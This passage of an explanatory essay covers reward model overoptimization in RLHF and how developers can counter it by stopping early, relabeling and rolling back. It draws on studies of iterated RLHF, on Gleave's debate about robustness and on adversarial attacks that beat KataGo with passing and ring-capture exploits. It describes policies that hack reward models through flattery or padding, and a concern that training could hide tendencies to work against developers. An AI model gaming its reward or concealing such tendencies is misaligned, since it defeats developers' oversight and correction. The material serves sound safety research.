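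Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to overoptimize, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same reward model score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### What changed the curves

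Policies overoptimized less against larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed as the reward model grew, while $b$ fell smoothly. Gao and colleagues interpret this fall as greater robustness to responses unlike the training data.

Training on more comparisons also helped, as long as they were new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass over them, whereas one pass over 8,000 did much better. A developer who wants a more robust reward model should therefore collect more comparisons instead of training longer on the ones they have.

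A larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between score and gold reward. The larger policy started out better and gained less. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with different KL penalties had about the same gold reward at the same divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping by making training settle sooner. It also raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. They therefore left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues similarly found that a penalty strong enough to prevent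 overoptimization with a single reward model also lowered final quality. A penalty is still useful to a developer who can't measure quality often enough to stop the run by hand.

In these experiments, the gold reward is correct by definition. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 30,000, it scored an answer about potholes highest. The gold rewards for these two answers were 0.48 and 0.55, so by this measure heavier optimization improved the response, although it replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

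### Several rounds of feedback

A developer can also interrupt training to collect labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the gold reward at the end is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b \ln k)$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, splitting the run into two rounds would increase the improvement by 69%, and splitting it into four by 139%. These figures assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together. The researchers expected the formula to fail for large $k$ but did not test this.

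Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold reward model labeled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They compared ways of carrying labels, reward models and policies over to the next round.

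Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, whether the reward model was trained on all the labels, a sample from every round or only the latest labels. The sample was the same size as one round's labels and did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of the benefit of keeping all the labels seems to come from the amount of data, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest.

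Combining reward models from different rounds helped less. Averaging their scores or their weights worked about as well as using the newest one. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the labels.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the reference policy in every round was the most robust option. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which would leave it little to learn from. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights produced steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover.

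For most methods, the gains leveled off after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimization after four. The gains slowed partly because the reward model's scores had moved closer to the gold reward, which left less to correct. However, the gap between the two still widened at high divergences in every round.

These results don't fit the assumptions behind the formula for $k$ rounds. If $a$ and $b$ stayed the same, later rounds would add as much as earlier ones. The distances also add up only if each round continues from the previous round's policy, and continuing that way was the least successful option.

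The first reward model may also have been unusually weak, which would make later rounds look more effective. It learned from labels on only 1,000 prompts, while Gao and colleagues' reward models needed 2,000 comparisons to learn much, though that threshold may not apply to a different model. By contrast, the retraining in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, described earlier, did not prevent overoptimization.

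### Does poor robustness only cost more labels?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023) argues that a policy trained on a learned reward model is at high risk of exploiting it. Human feedback can correct the reward model during training, but the policy may find exploits faster than people can respond. Gleave therefore favors methods that tolerate flawed reward models over attempts to make them robust.

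A commenter on the post objected that ordinary RLHF already works despite these flaws. A reward model only has to be right about the responses the current policy is likely to write. Each batch of human labels makes it reliable on a slightly wider range of responses, so the policy can safely train a little longer. On this view, poor robustness only means that developers need more labels. The commenter expected this need to shrink, because larger models learn more from each label and companies have a strong incentive to make training efficient. The argument holds only if the human labelers can't be fooled.

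Gleave agreed that a reward model's remaining flaws don't matter if the policy turns out well, and that the worst likely result in ordinary RLHF is a policy that moves from one exploit to another without improving. But he thought the number of extra labels could be enormous. It would grow linearly if the reward model generalized correctly from each correction, but could grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits individually.

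Suppose a policy can combine ten bad habits, such as flattery, padding and unwarranted confidence. Ten corrections are enough if correcting a habit once teaches the reward model to discount it everywhere, but the reward model needs 1,023 if it has to learn about every combination separately. Gleave pointed out that a developer who needs that many corrections might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human feedback.

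The experiments on repeated feedback mostly support the commenter. Wolf and colleagues added labels for the same number of prompts each round, and the reward model became more accurate on the responses the policy was producing. Their results don't suggest that the need for labels was growing exponentially. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models generally improved faster with more data above the 2,000-comparison threshold. But four rounds with small models are a limited test. Gleave was more worried about long runs that teach a policy abilities its reference policy lacks, where people might not be able to supply labels quickly enough.

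The results also favor a version of the commenter's proposal in which the policy restarts in each round. Regular feedback worked well with restarts, but not when an overoptimized policy continued training with a better reward model. A reward model that is accurate near the current policy may not be enough if that policy is already bad and no longer explores alternatives.

The assumption that people can't be fooled is harder to defend. Both sets of experiments satisfied it automatically, because the gold reward defined quality. If a policy exploits a preference that human raters share, such as one for longer responses, their new labels will reinforce the exploit, however many are collected. The same problem arises with responses too complex for people to judge.

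Labels that arrive every 50 training steps could also come too late, because some of the rewarded words in Prime Intellect's experiments spread to half of the stories in fewer steps than that. A late warning does much less harm if the developer has saved earlier copies of the policy, because the developer then loses only the computing time since the last good copy.

### Rolling the policy back

Gleave proposed making this a regular part of training. The developer trains a policy on the current reward model and has people judge its responses. Then the developer restores the last saved policy, updates the reward model with the judgments and trains again. Once people approve of the resulting policy, it becomes the new saved policy. This discards any training that rewarded bad behavior, instead of trying to undo it.

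A reward model doesn't need to be as robust if the developer updates it after training a policy against it. It can give an exploit a high score once, as long as it doesn't do so again after the correction. The developer can also compare the policies trained before and after the update. A large difference may be a sign that the labelers overlooked an exploit.

Gleave expected rollback to need more labels than ordinary RLHF, and suggested using the slowdown to measure how much poor robustness hinders training. If a developer needs three attempts for every 100 steps of approved training, the policy trains for 300 steps to advance by 100. If the number of attempts grows as the policy improves, the reward model is failing to generalize from its corrections.

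He also wanted to discard bad training because rewarding bad behavior, even briefly, might make the policy tend to work against its developers, and later training might hide this tendency instead of removing it. The commenter thought exploits were mostly harmless and would appear early enough for companies to fix them. Wolf and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that overoptimization does lasting damage, but the damage seems to have come from a loss of variety, not from a hidden tendency. Their full restart is the closest test of rollback so far, but they did not try returning to the last policy that people had approved, which would preserve more progress.

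### Repeated hardening in Go

The board game Go provides a longer record of attack and repair. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and longer searches make it stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but could not access its weights or gradients.

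The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. In these games, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker was not winning by playing well, since amateurs could beat it easily.

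KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The ring attacker then lost all 50 games in one test against an updated KataGo. After the attacker trained more against the updated program, it won 47% of games at a high search setting, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training the attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network design caused the vulnerability. The researchers trained new attackers against each defense. The first two rows of the table show Wang and colleagues' results.

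| Defense | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
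| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defense worked against the attacks it was trained on. During the nine rounds, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, and it kept beating the earlier ones because its training data still included their games. This matches Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping old labels helps. But a new attacker could find another kind of ring. The differences between rings looked minor to people and didn't make the rings harder to defend against, but KataGo apparently had to learn to handle many of the rings separately.

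The hardening made attacks more difficult. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program, but it won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied supply of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

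The attackers in three of the nine rounds did poorly even against the version of KataGo they had trained against. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, they could have concluded that the defense had worked. But the attacker from the last round beat those versions too, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training. Similarly, one policy's failure to exploit a reward model is weak evidence that the next policy will fail.

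### How far the Go results apply

The Go results support Gleave's doubts about generalization, but Go differs from reward modeling in several ways. The main difference is that the attacker adapted last in the Go experiments, where Tseng and colleagues froze each defended program and then trained new attackers against it. A developer training a policy against a reward model can stop once the policy is good enough, so the reward model doesn't need to withstand every later policy.

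A Go attacker also plays too badly to win without an exploit. A policy can raise its score by giving better responses, and the KL penalty discourages some exploits, so a policy is less likely than a Go attacker to depend entirely on them.

Other differences make reward modeling harder. The rules of Go determine who won, so every game automatically has a correct label, but people have to judge a policy's responses and can be wrong. Searching for longer can also make KataGo harder to exploit, while a typical reward model scores a response in a single pass.

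The balance of computing power between attacker and defender is also different. The two attackers trained against KataGo's nine-round defense used less than 5% and 26% as much computing power as the defended program. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, training an ordinary policy took six times as many GPU hours as training the reward model, not counting the original training of either language model. A policy may therefore put more pressure on a reward model, relative to the computing power used to train the reward model, than these attackers put on KataGo.

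### When to stop, relabel or roll back

A developer needs two measurements at each check. One is how often people prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's. The other is how often the reward model agrees with people on fresh pairs of the current policy's responses, which tests whether it is still right where it needs to be. These invented figures show how the two might develop:

| Training step | KL divergence | Average score | Preferred to reference policy | Agreement on fresh pairs |
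|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 nats | 0.6 | 58% | 71% |
| 200 | 16 nats | 1.1 | 64% | 70% |
| 300 | 36 nats | 1.6 | 65% | 63% |
| 400 | 64 nats | 2.1 | 57% | 54% |

At step 300 the policy is still good, but the reward model has become less reliable on the policy's responses, so the developer should pause training and relabel. A developer who waited until step 400 should return to the policy from step 200 because, although the one from step 300 looks equally good, the reward model was already less accurate by then.

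1. Save copies of the policy often, even if people label its responses less often. Exploits can spread within a few dozen steps, and a rollback is only as good as the copies available. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so checks at regular steps are evenly spaced in $d$.

2. Stop when people's preference for the policy has leveled off and the reward model still agrees with them. More training would add risk for little gain. With 400 comparisons, the preference rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so treat smaller differences as noise and keep the earlier copy. The curves above suggest that stopping somewhat early costs little.

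3. Relabel when agreement on fresh pairs falls but quality hasn't. First have two people label some of the same pairs. If they disagree with each other more often than before, the policy's responses may simply have become more alike. Otherwise, add the new labels to all the old ones and retrain the reward model. The policy can continue from its current copy if its responses are still varied and show no common exploit.

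4. Roll back when quality falls or an exploit becomes common. Reading 300 responses gives a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 1% of them. Restore the last copy from before the exploit began to spread, and retrain the reward model before continuing. If nobody can tell when it began, restart from the reference policy.

5. Check a new reward model with more than one policy run before trusting it. Use different random seeds, and start at least one run from the reference policy. In Go, attackers that started from an early copy found the gift attack and a new kind of ring.

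6. Keep count of the labels and attempts that each round needs. If later rounds need no more than earlier ones, further rounds are worthwhile until quality levels off. If the need keeps growing, or the new exploits are variations on ones that people have already corrected, the reward model isn't generalizing. The developer should then shorten the runs, change the reward model's training data or objective, or have people judge the policy's responses directly.
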